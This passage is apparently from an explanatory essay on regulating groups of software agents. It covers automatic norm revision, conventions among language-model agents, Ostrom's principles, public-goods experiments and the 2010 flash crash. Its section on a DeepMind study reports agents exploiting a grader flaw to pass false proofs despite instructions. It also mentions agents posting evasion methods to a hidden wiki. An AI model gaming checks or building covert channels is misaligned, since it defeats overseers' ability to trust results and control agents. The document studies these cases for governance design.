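4. If the norm is worth having but success is more likely when agents break it, it relaxes the norm to make the useful behaviour legal.
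5. If success is more likely when agents obey, it works out whether the failures more probably occurred with the norm broken or obeyed. If broken, it strengthens the norm or replaces it with a different one. If obeyed, it leaves the norm alone or strengthens it.
6. It puts into force a set of norms that fits these suggestions and that it hasn't tried before, then starts again.

The 2018 version changes only the norms. In a second paper, *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), the program keeps the norm and changes the sanction, which requires an estimate of how much different types of agent would pay to break the rule.

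As a hypothetical example, suppose that a road has four equally large groups of drivers. One will pay up to €2 to speed, another up to €1, a third speeds only if it is free, and the fourth never wants to. A fine of €1 then leaves 50% of drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of €2 leaves 25%, and a fine of €3 leaves none. Suppose also that traffic flows well 90% of the time when drivers obey and 60% of the time when they don't. With a fine of €1, if half of them speed, the overall rate is

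0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

If the city wants 84%, the rate has to rise by 9 percentage points. Each one-point drop in speeding adds 0.3 points, so speeding has to fall by 30 points, to 20%. The program chooses the fine with the closest predicted effect, €2. That should bring the rate to 82.5%, just short of the target, so another revision will follow. Dell'Anna and colleagues call this strategy *sensitivity*. A simpler strategy, *synergy*, determines only whether there should be more or fewer violations, then tries the nearest new sanction in that direction.

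### Searching for better traffic rules

The 2018 experiment simulated traffic in the German city of Eichstätt, with 600 cars by day and 300 by night. One car in ten was a smart car that the city could require to use a central navigation service, and these cars followed its routes 80% of the time. The city could also choose how to control junctions. It had 12 possible sets of norms for each of four contexts (day or night, normal or extreme weather), which gave 12⁴ = 20,736 ways to regulate the traffic. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested 84 of them. The objectives were an average trip time of less than 2.5 times the ideal and fewer than four accidents a day.

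They compared two versions of their method with three searches that tried nearby combinations without using what the data showed about the norms. The averages below give the number of revisions needed to find an acceptable combination:

| Required chance of meeting both objectives | Acceptable combinations | Without data on norms | With data on norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 of 84 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
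| **40%** | 8 of 84 | 22.4 | 8.5 |
| **37%** | 15 of 84 | 15.5 | 1.9 |

Learning from the data helped a great deal when several combinations were good enough, but hardly at all when the only two good ones were unlike the rest. All the searches eventually found an acceptable combination, because they would have tried all 84 if necessary. Even the best rules met both objectives only 54% of the time, and a program that chooses from a fixed set of options can't do better than the best one in the set.

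The number of revisions also matters because each one takes time. The program in this experiment received only one update per simulated day on whether the objectives had been met. If 30 days were enough to judge each combination, 72 revisions would take almost six years.

The 2019 experiment used a two-lane ring road with either 40 or 100 cars, and sometimes a stationary car blocking the outer lane. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested speed limits of 3 and 8 metres per second, with sanctions of 0 to 3 units for breaking them. They tried both limits on three populations: one with equal numbers of the four types of driver described above, one with 75% cautious drivers, and one with 75% of the type willing to accept the largest sanctions. The objectives were to keep trips reasonably short and have fewer than 10% of cars at a standstill.

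There were 256 ways to assign sanctions to the four contexts, and each search started once from each of them. The two informed strategies, sensitivity and synergy, needed 5.0 and 14.7 steps on average, compared with 31.5 for the best uninformed search. Sensitivity was about six times as fast as that search, but synergy was slower than it in two of the six scenarios. The group averages, 9.85 steps for the informed strategies and 92.39 for the three uninformed ones, exaggerate the advantage because one very poor uninformed search averaged 209 steps.

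One of those scenarios shows that more obedience isn't always better. With mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second, only 10 of the 256 assignments were good enough, and in all 10 some drivers broke the limit. With 40 cars and an obstacle, for instance, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. The maximum sanction would have made every driver obey but missed the objectives. Synergy did badly here because it indicated whether to raise or lower the sanction but not by how much.

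A regulator could take this as a reason to let some agents pay to break the rule, which preserves their norm autonomy. It could also suspect that 3 metres per second is too slow, but a program that changes only sanctions can't test that. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, uses data from the running system to revise the prohibitions themselves.

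### When the data mislead

Correlation can make a useful rule look harmful. Crowding on a ring road makes trips longer, and it often keeps drivers who would like to speed within the limit. A program that didn't account for crowding might infer that obeying the limit causes delays.

Here is a hypothetical example from the warehouse. The aisles are busy half the time, and the objective is to deliver everything on time in a given hour:

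| | Share of hours in which robots obey | On time when they obey | On time when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet hours** | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| **Busy hours** | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| **All hours** | 50% | 59% | 81% |

Obeying the limit raises the delivery success rate by 5 percentage points in both quiet and busy hours. Over all hours, though, obedience seems to reduce success from 81% to 59%, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because most of the obedient hours are busy, when deliveries fail more often.

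Dell'Anna and colleagues avoid the mistake on the ring road by including traffic density in the network, but a regulator can do this only for causes it has thought of and can measure. A more general remedy is to experiment, for instance by tossing a coin each night to decide whether the limit applies. Nights with and without the limit should then be alike in every other respect, including those nobody recorded. The revision loop does test its own suggestions, and these trials can show that a rule it removed was useful, but only after the warehouse has operated without that rule for a while.

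False alarms can also hide how much harm violations do. Both experiments assume perfect monitoring. Suppose instead that the operator uses the monitor with 58 alarms per 1,000 actions, and that deliveries succeed 90% of the time after a lawful action and 60% after a violation. Since most flagged actions are lawful, about 85% of them are followed by a successful delivery. The operator would therefore estimate that violations reduce success by about 5 percentage points, when they actually reduce it by 30, and may drop a valuable rule.

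Collecting enough data also gets harder as the number of norms grows. Each norm can be obeyed, broken or switched off, so ten norms have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations in each context, and a real system will never produce most of them. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that their network may become unmanageable with many norms, and suggest using known relationships between the norms to simplify it.

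### What revision costs the agents

Agents make plans that depend on the rules. Suppose a £3,000 sensor would last for years and save a firm £20 a night under the current traffic law. If the law is permanent, the sensor pays for itself in 150 nights. If there is a 1% chance each night that the operator changes the law and makes the sensor useless, the firm can expect only about 100 nights of savings, worth £2,000, and shouldn't buy it. Even if each revision improves the law, firms could still be worse off because they can't rely on any version.

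The simulated drivers didn't buy equipment or plan ahead, so neither experiment measures this cost. Synergy limits the size of each change, for stability, by choosing the nearest sanction it hasn't tried. A regulator could also revise rules only on dates announced in advance, or guarantee each version for a minimum period. Both would delay fixing a bad rule, so a regulator might want an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous.

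Frequent changes also interfere with the measurements. The first step of the loop relies on agents behaving consistently long enough for the estimates to settle. Agents that learn by trial and error may take weeks to adjust to a new fine, and until then the regulator is partly measuring their response to the old one.

Agents may also change their behaviour to influence the results. Some will aim at what the monitor checks rather than what the rule is for, like a lecturer who pads feedback to reach the minimum length. Agents can also distort the measure of the rule's objective. If the city counts stationary cars, a car creeping forward at walking pace counts as moving, although its driver is no better off.

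When a program revises the rule automatically, agents can also try to change it. A group of firms that dislikes the speed limit could have its robots break it in quiet hours, when deliveries go well anyway, and obey it in busy ones. If the program doesn't take crowding into account, the data will look like those in the table above, and the program will relax the limit. The firms could also lie about how much they would pay to speed. If the operator sets the fine just above the highest amount any firm reports, each has a reason to report a lower amount.

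Deciding by coin toss when the limit applies makes the first trick harder, because the firms no longer choose when they are counted as obeying it. They could still cause jams on the nights when the limit is in force, but they would lose some of their own deliveries. To counter the second trick, the operator can estimate the firms' willingness to pay from what their robots do at different fines, which is harder to fake than an answer to a question. The operator can also have a person review each suggested revision before it takes effect. If nearly all the recorded violations happened at three in the morning, the reviewer has good reason to leave the limit in place.

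## Can agents make and enforce their own rules?

In most of the systems described so far, a designer or an operator chose the rules. Agents that meet often enough can also develop their own. Suppose the operator sets no rule for the corridor, and each robot copies whatever has worked best so far. If two robots both keep right, each earns 3 points. If both keep left, they must slow down for a row of shelves, and each earns 2. If they choose different sides, they block each other and earn nothing. When a share *x* of the robots keeps right, keeping right earns 3*x* on average and keeping left earns 2(1 − *x*), so keeping right earns more only if *x* is above 40%.

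Whichever side pays better attracts more robots, and so pays better still. Before long every robot keeps to the same side, even though it may be the worse one, and none would gain by changing alone. If ten robots pick their first side at random, four or fewer start on the right about 38% of the time. The group then settles on the left, where each robot earns 2 instead of 3.

Agents can also punish whoever departs from a convention, which makes bad rules more stable as well as good ones. If ten sellers each take £1 of business from any rival that undercuts the agreed price, undercutting costs that rival £10, and customers keep paying too much. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers themselves made the rule that set minimum prices.

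A central program can help a convention form without imposing it. In *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi compared two ways for simulated cars to share a road junction. In the first, Silk, a central program sets a few laws that cars can't break and recommends norms that each car may accept or reject. In the second, Cha, each car watches for conflicts and creates norms itself. Both methods produced norms that resolved the conflicts, so the cars didn't need the central program, at least at one junction.

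### How language models settle on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for the same process among language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025). In their standard experiment, a program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters but has no information that it belongs to a larger population, and there is no reward for agreement across the population.

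In populations built on each of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, the agents came to agree on a single letter. With all but the oldest model, they did so by about the 15th round. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200, and when they had 26 letters to choose from.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good choices, and the most frequent winners differed between models. This was partly because some models were already biased towards certain letters. But a population could also be biased towards a letter when its agents, tested one at a time, were not.

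Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, this had risen to 56.3%. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed, but they treated the two letters differently after two failures. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up as agents meet, so a regulator who wants to know which convention a population will adopt has to run the agents together and observe the result.

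The experiment also tested how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. After everyone had agreed on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent among 48, with Llama 3) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

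In an open system, then, a firm might be able to choose everyone's convention by bringing in a few robots that never vary their behaviour. The convention in the experiment was a letter, and no letter was better than any other, so the experiment can't show whether agents would resist a change that made them worse off. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and a mixed population might have no shared favourite.

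### Rules for a shared resource

In the corridor and the naming game, every agent wants to do what the others do. A shared resource, such as Anthropic's job queue, is harder to manage because each user gains by taking more, but all of them lose if everyone takes more.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying human versions of this problem, such as how people share irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. A standard prediction was that self-interested users would ruin a shared resource unless an outsider imposed rules. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) sets out the evidence against it. In experiments where people can keep their money or pay into a common fund, they start by contributing 40–60% of it, although a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Contributions then fall, and in the last round over 70% of people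 give nothing, but many will spend their own money to punish those who give too little. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a shared resource, and that letting them communicate is enough to reduce this.

From fieldwork, Ostrom identified eight features of the communities whose shared resources had lasted for generations:

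1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules on taking and contributing suit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to make and change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so they depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to organise.
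8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, nested in layers.

Bardhan's study of 48 Indian irrigation systems provides some direct support for the third principle. Farmers maintained the canals less well where they believed a local elite had made the rules, and they reported frequent violations where a government agency allocated the water.

Rules from outside can weaken cooperation that already exists. Ostrom describes an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which an imposed mechanism made groups cooperate more, but after it was removed they cooperated less than groups that had never had it. She suggests the worst arrangement may be an outside authority that makes rules but enforces them weakly, because people then have less reason to develop their own norms and cheats run little risk.

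Elinor Ostrom's explanation of why self-government works relies on some people cooperating as long as enough others do, and some being willing to punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Software agents may lack both traits, so her principles need to be tested again on them.

### Turning the principles into code

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, states the first six principles in the *Event Calculus*, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true. For example, a member under a sanction has the power to appeal. If it does, and the group settles disputes by arbitration, the agent in the role of head has the power to uphold the appeal. Upholding it lowers the member's sanction level by one and removes one offence from its record. Because the principles are written in this logic,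 a program can work out from the list of past events who holds which role, what each agent may do, and which sanctions apply.

The rules are also layered. One rule divides the resource, for example by queue or by equal ration. A rule above it lets the members vote on which method to use, and a third determines how to count the votes. So members can change the lower rules while the upper ones stay fixed.

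For the tests, Pitt and colleagues translated the logic into an ordinary computer program. A pool held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. Each of the 100 members wanted about 50 units at a time, and 20 outsiders had no right to any. A group failed if it emptied the pool or lost all its members.

In the first tests, every member obeyed but half the outsiders stole. With clear boundaries alone, the pool was empty after about 140 steps. When the group also had a method for dividing the resource, about a fifth of the trials lasted more than twice as long. When members could vote on the method, every group survived to the end.

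This result supports letting members make the rules less strongly than it seems to. The members and the outside authority used the same criteria, but the members voted at every step, while the authority reviewed the method only once every 50 steps. The vote won because it was faster. An outside regulator that reacted at every step might have done as well, since these simulated members, unlike Bardhan's farmers, were no more likely to obey a rule because they had helped to make it.

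In the next, harsher tests, half the members could take up to 20% more than their share, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. With only the first three principles, four fifths of the groups emptied the pool before step 140. Monitoring with expulsion for a first offence saved most of the pools, but it expelled far more than the 50 members inclined to cheat. With graduated sanctions, the group suspended a member for five steps for a first offence, ten for a second and 15 for a third before resorting to expulsion. No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed. A right of appeal kept even more members, but it let a few cheats off and a few pools failed.

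The right amount of monitoring depended on who was in the group. Each check on a member cost 50 units, as much as a member usually wanted for itself. The table gives the amount that agents managed to take from the pool over a whole run, as a share of the theoretical maximum, when nobody made accidental errors:

| | No checks on members | 1% of members checked per step | 10% checked per step |
|---|---|---|---|
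| **All members obey** | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| **Half are inclined to cheat** | 30% | 37% | 65% |

In an honest group, frequent checks used up the resource they were supposed to protect. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for such groups to last, but the table suggests they aren't all necessary, because an honest group did best without the fourth. The researchers also programmed the agents to consider behaving better after a sanction. The tests therefore show what graduated sanctions achieve if agents respond to them, but not whether language-model agents would respond.

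### Will language-model agents punish one another?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents built on the same model play a *public-goods game* for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share a pot, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns most by giving nothing. But if every agent gives nothing, each ends the round with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it would have if they all gave everything.

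Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, members have 20 more tokens they can use to reward or punish one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so no agent can build a reputation.

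The design follows an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with people, whose results are in the first row. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| | Mean contribution | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
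| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| **o3-mini, high effort (one run)** | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| **o1-preview (one run)** | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less than any model in the other rows. Heavy free-riding was worst in the two o1 models, while o3-mini at medium effort never did it and kept giving roughly half its tokens. The finding is a reason to worry that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative, but it doesn't measure how current agents behave, because two of the rows are each based on a single run and newer models have since replaced all five.

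The o1-mini agents chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. They often justified contributing nothing there with the textbook argument that the group had no way to enforce cooperation.

People relied mainly on punishment, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence. But rewards have an advantage, because they only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens. Llama agents contributed much more than GPT-4o agents yet ended each round with slightly less, about 47 tokens against 48. Based on contributions alone, the Llama agents should have ended with about 51. The difference of about 4 tokens equals the amount that one punishment per agent per round would destroy.

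Punishment is worthwhile only if the target contributes more afterwards. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the option to punish slightly lowered contributions, and the agents hardly adjusted to one another in any case. People's contributions fall from round to round as they see others free-ride. The Qwen 2.5 agents' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and didn't drop even in a final round announced in the instructions. Peer punishment can't do much to change the behaviour of an agent that doesn't learn from earlier rounds.

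Agents might also write sanctions into their own rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents, all built on GPT-OSS-120B, propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. Other groups played under fixed rules that a search program had developed by trial and error. In the public-goods game, the fixed rules required agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. Groups under these rules scored 0.47 on a scale combining productivity, survival and lack of harm, where the highest possible score was about 0.60. Groups that voted scored 0.38, and groups with no rules scored 0.34.

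The researchers then changed the game so that the pot shrank to three quarters of what agents put in, which made contributing wasteful. The fixed rules still required full contributions, and groups under them now scored lowest, at 0.48. The groups that voted could see that the game was different, and they scored 0.54. In a third setting, where agents traded in pairs, neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

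In 30 runs, no group that voted on its rules told members to pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues call this structural, arguing that a self-governing group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members. But every long-lived self-governing community Ostrom knew of monitored and sanctioned its own members, so the reluctance may be specific to this one model. The agents did not reject all penalties. One of their typical rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions, but it relied on agents complying voluntarily.

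### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, describes a much larger group of agents that tried to police itself. The researchers had wanted to see how agents collaborate on mathematics, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Some were easy, and others were open problems.

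The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system put it in the library, where every agent could study it, and closed that problem to everyone else. Each agent's instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit for it. The agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run ended.

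In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them, prover-theta, got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that made it accept worthless proofs. The false proofs went into the library with the others, and agents looking for good techniques found them there and worked out the trick. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the study's division of the agents into four types:

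| | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploiters** | 9% | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| **Converts** | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| **Whistleblowers** | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| **Unaware** | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs and never noticed |

The converts' reasons fit the deterrence condition. They saw the grader accept false proofs and nobody lose credit, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. Its estimate of *p*, as defined earlier, had fallen to about zero. Agents also had less and less reason to stay honest, because a cheat could submit first and close the problem after they had spent a long time on a real proof. Ostrom thought the worst arrangement might be a rule imposed from outside with hardly any enforcement, and this case comes close to that.

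The objectors tried almost every option they had. One agent, prover-beta, inspected the library, warned three others privately, filed bug reports and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. A third, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several objectors and some of the converts suggested repairs to the grader.

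None of this stopped the cheating, even though objectors outnumbered cheats 24 to 14. The objectors couldn't remove a false proof from the library, formally dispute a claim or penalise anyone.

The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. But all the agents were copies of one model, and the shares may be quite different for another. At least one objector also suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, and agents that suspect a test may object more readily than they would in real work.

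### Would self-government have stopped the cheating?

DeepMind's researchers conclude that developers should give agents open, monitored channels and a say in the rules, and use graduated sanctions. The Indian Express quotes their warning that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. The hidden message board in the Hugging Face attack is evidence for this, and Clark describes another case. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left some 18,000 posts there to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

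These cases show that isolating agents is difficult, but not that a group with open channels behaves better than a truly isolated one. In the DeepMind run, objectors could detect the fraud because the false proofs were public, but most of the cheats also learned the trick that way. Even prover-rho's public warning described the kind of trick involved. Without the library, each agent would have had to discover the flaw itself or hear of it in a message, which would probably have been slower. The researchers didn't compare runs with and without the library, so nobody knows whether the extra cheating or the extra scrutiny matters more.

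Agents can keep a shared library but restrict what enters it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to the memory that agents share. An entry becomes common property only after it meets a standard of evidence, and it carries a record of its origin and of who disagreed. A person or an agreed procedure makes the final decision. The paper presents this as a design hypothesis. In the DeepMind run, the grader's approval was the only standard of evidence, so once the grader failed, nothing else kept false proofs out of the library.

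The researchers didn't test sanctions either, and their effect would depend heavily on details such as how many votes it took to remove a proof. If it took a majority of all 100 agents, the 24 objectors would need 27 more votes from agents that hadn't noticed anything wrong. If any three agents could remove a proof, the objectors could act at once, but the 14 cheats could remove honest proofs just as easily. Many objectors demanded penalties, but they asked the organisers to impose them. Agents seldom punished one another in the public-goods games, so the objectors might not have used such a power themselves.

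Speed would be another difficulty, because the cheats closed a problem about every 48 seconds during those 27 minutes. If a graduated scheme had begun with a warning and waited for a second offence, most of the problems could have been closed before it penalised anyone. But a slow procedure could still have worked if it had allowed somebody to delete the false proofs and reopen the problems, since the proofs would then have done little lasting harm.

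The researchers argue that cheats will keep finding flaws in graders faster than anyone can repair them. That is a reason not to rely on repairs alone, though repairing this flaw would have made this particular trick impossible. The organisers could also have made cheating less rewarding by keeping each problem open until two other agents, picked at random, had approved the proof. Even with all 14 cheats active, both checkers would be cheats only about 1.6% of the time. How well this worked would depend mainly on whether the 62 agents that never noticed the fraud would have recognised a false proof if asked to check one.

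## Who can regulate agents that belong to different owners?

One company ran all 100 agents in the DeepMind experiment, so it could delete the false proofs, change the grader or switch everything off. In a market, nobody has that power over everyone's agents. A regulator has to identify the agent that acted, trace it to a responsible person or company, and impose a sanction that they would want to avoid. Stock and futures exchanges have dealt with this problem for decades, because programs with different owners trade on them.

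### From the robot to whoever answers for it

Suppose a robot knocks over a shelf in the shared warehouse and drives off. If the camera shows only a grey robot, the operator can't fine anyone. A number plate would identify the robot, but the operator also needs a register that links the plate to a firm. Even then, a fine works only if the firm has money the operator can collect or wants to keep using the warehouse.

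Owners don't always want others to recognise their agents. In autumn 2025, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, began shopping on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued, alleging that Comet disguised its automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity called the suit an attack on user choice. According to *Agentic AI's Next Iteration* (National Law Review, 2026), one question the dispute raises is whether agents must identify themselves. A shop that can recognise agents can protect itself from faulty ones, but it can also turn away agents that compare its prices with a rival's.

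Tracing harm is harder when several agents cause it together. Suppose three robots are enough to block a fire exit, and four robots from four firms park in front of it. If any one of them had stayed away, the other three would still have blocked the exit, so each firm can truthfully claim that its robot made no difference. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and by that test none of the four caused it. The operator can avoid this problem by forbidding every robot to stop within three metres of the exit. Any robot that stops there then breaks the rule, whatever the others do.

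The philosopher Christian List calls such cases *responsibility gaps*. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, he says that corporate liability fills some of them, because a company can be made to pay even when no employee is to blame. But he counts a group as an agent only if it has goals, some representation of its surroundings, and the ability to act on them. A crowd moving through a public space doesn't qualify, and neither would four robots that happen to park at the same exit. A company also has assets to lose, and List asks how one would punish an AI system. For now, the practical answer is to sanction its owner.

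### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. The trouble began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their findings and the exchange's records give this sequence:

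1. At 2:32 p.m., an investor's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion according to Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures*. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44.
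3. They increasingly traded with one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. At 2:45:28, after the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points.

The sell program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers. At 9% of volume, those 27,000 trades would have let the program sell about 2,400 more contracts. The official lessons, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), warn that high volume is not a reliable sign of *liquidity*, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

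CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause worked by giving buyers time to return. Its length may also have helped. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on high-frequency trading, shows that in the three days before the crash the fast traders traded with a price movement for about five seconds and against it after ten.

According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the S&P 500 was about 4.4% below the previous day's close at 2:40, 8.6% below at its lowest, and 4.9% below at 3:00. Some individual shares fell much further. Dealers who had to quote a price at all times had posted *stub quotes*, such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious bids disappeared, programs sold at the stub quotes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier.

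Investigators could reconstruct all this because each order carried an identity. CME Group counted more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs in the E-mini market around the time of the crash. Even so, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the full findings appeared only on 30 September. US authorities took nearly five years to charge Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with manipulating the same market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel. He was extradited and pleaded guilty in 2016.

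### Blocking trades before they happen

The first new rule came a month after the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*, it paused trading in a selected share when the price moved 10% or more in five minutes. But a program could still sell the share at one cent in the moment before the pause began.

Since April 2013, *price bands* have prevented such trades. A central processor sets an upper and a lower limit around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), the limits for shares above $3 are 5% either side for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for the rest. For shares between $0.75 and $3, they are 20%. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at a limit for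 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to judge whether the company is really worth less.

Another rule applies before an order reaches the exchange. Some brokers used to let clients send unchecked orders straight to the market under the brokers' names. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders above a client's credit limit and orders that look like mistakes.

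| Rule | Effect on a trading program | Type |
|---|---|---|
| **Price bands** | It can't trade outside the limits | Regimentation |
| **Trading pauses** | It can't trade until the market reopens | Regimentation |
| **Checks by the broker** | Its order never reaches the exchange | Regimentation |
| **Cancelling erroneous trades** | Its trade is reversed afterwards | Cancellation |
| **Bans on disruptive orders** | It can send them, but its owner may be fined | Enforcement |

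The rules that regiment the programs depend on enforcement against companies. The price bands are officially called the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan. In a letter about overnight trading, the exchanges that run the plan explain that every trading venue must maintain and enforce written policies designed to keep trades within the limits. A venue or broker that neglects its controls can be fined. The SEC therefore doesn't need to understand or even identify every trading program. It supervises a much smaller number of registered companies, which can lose their licences, and those companies block the programs' prohibited orders.

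Regulators can also fine a program's owner. The traders' forum NexusFi reports that the Chicago Board of Trade fined a trading firm, Hertshten Group, $95,000 over repeated patterns of looping messages before the market opened. On one day in July 2024, these messages helped trigger an automatic pause in an interest-rate futures market. On another day, the distortion spread to other markets through software that links their orders. Analysts at the firm's subsidiary in India had taken part, but the exchange settled with the firm itself.

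### What the price bands achieved

The bands ran as an experiment for six years before the SEC made them permanent. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cited the exchanges' finding that fewer trades had to be cancelled. It also cited a study by SEC economists, who found less extreme short-lived volatility than under the earlier pauses, though the result depended on their method.

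The bands also caused halts that served no purpose. They used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and when they narrowed at 9:45, some traders' quotes were left outside them. More than 21% of all limit events and pauses occurred in the next five minutes. If they had been spread evenly over the day's 78 five-minute periods, each would have had 1.3%. Early trading is volatile, which accounts for some of the difference, but one commenter told the SEC that out-of-date quotes had caused some of the halts.

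On 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening, trading was halted 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some securities reopened at inaccurate prices, which set off another pause. Trading firms told the SEC that the narrowing of the price bands at 9:45 had also impeded the recovery. Since November 2017, a paused share can resume trading only after an auction on its main exchange, and the range of permitted auction prices widens gradually if the auction needs more time. The 2019 order ended the double-width price bands in the morning.

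Narrower bands aren't always better. In 2023 the exchanges proposed narrowing the bands from 10% to 5% for the less heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. They estimated that the change would have blocked trades worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million during the period they studied. In a later analysis, prices moved back towards their earlier level more than 60% of the time, which suggests that most of the blocked trades would have been at bad prices. In many of the other cases, though, the new price may have been right, and a narrower band would have delayed it. In 2024 the SEC rejected the proposal because the exchanges, which had the burden of proof, hadn't shown that it met the legal standard.

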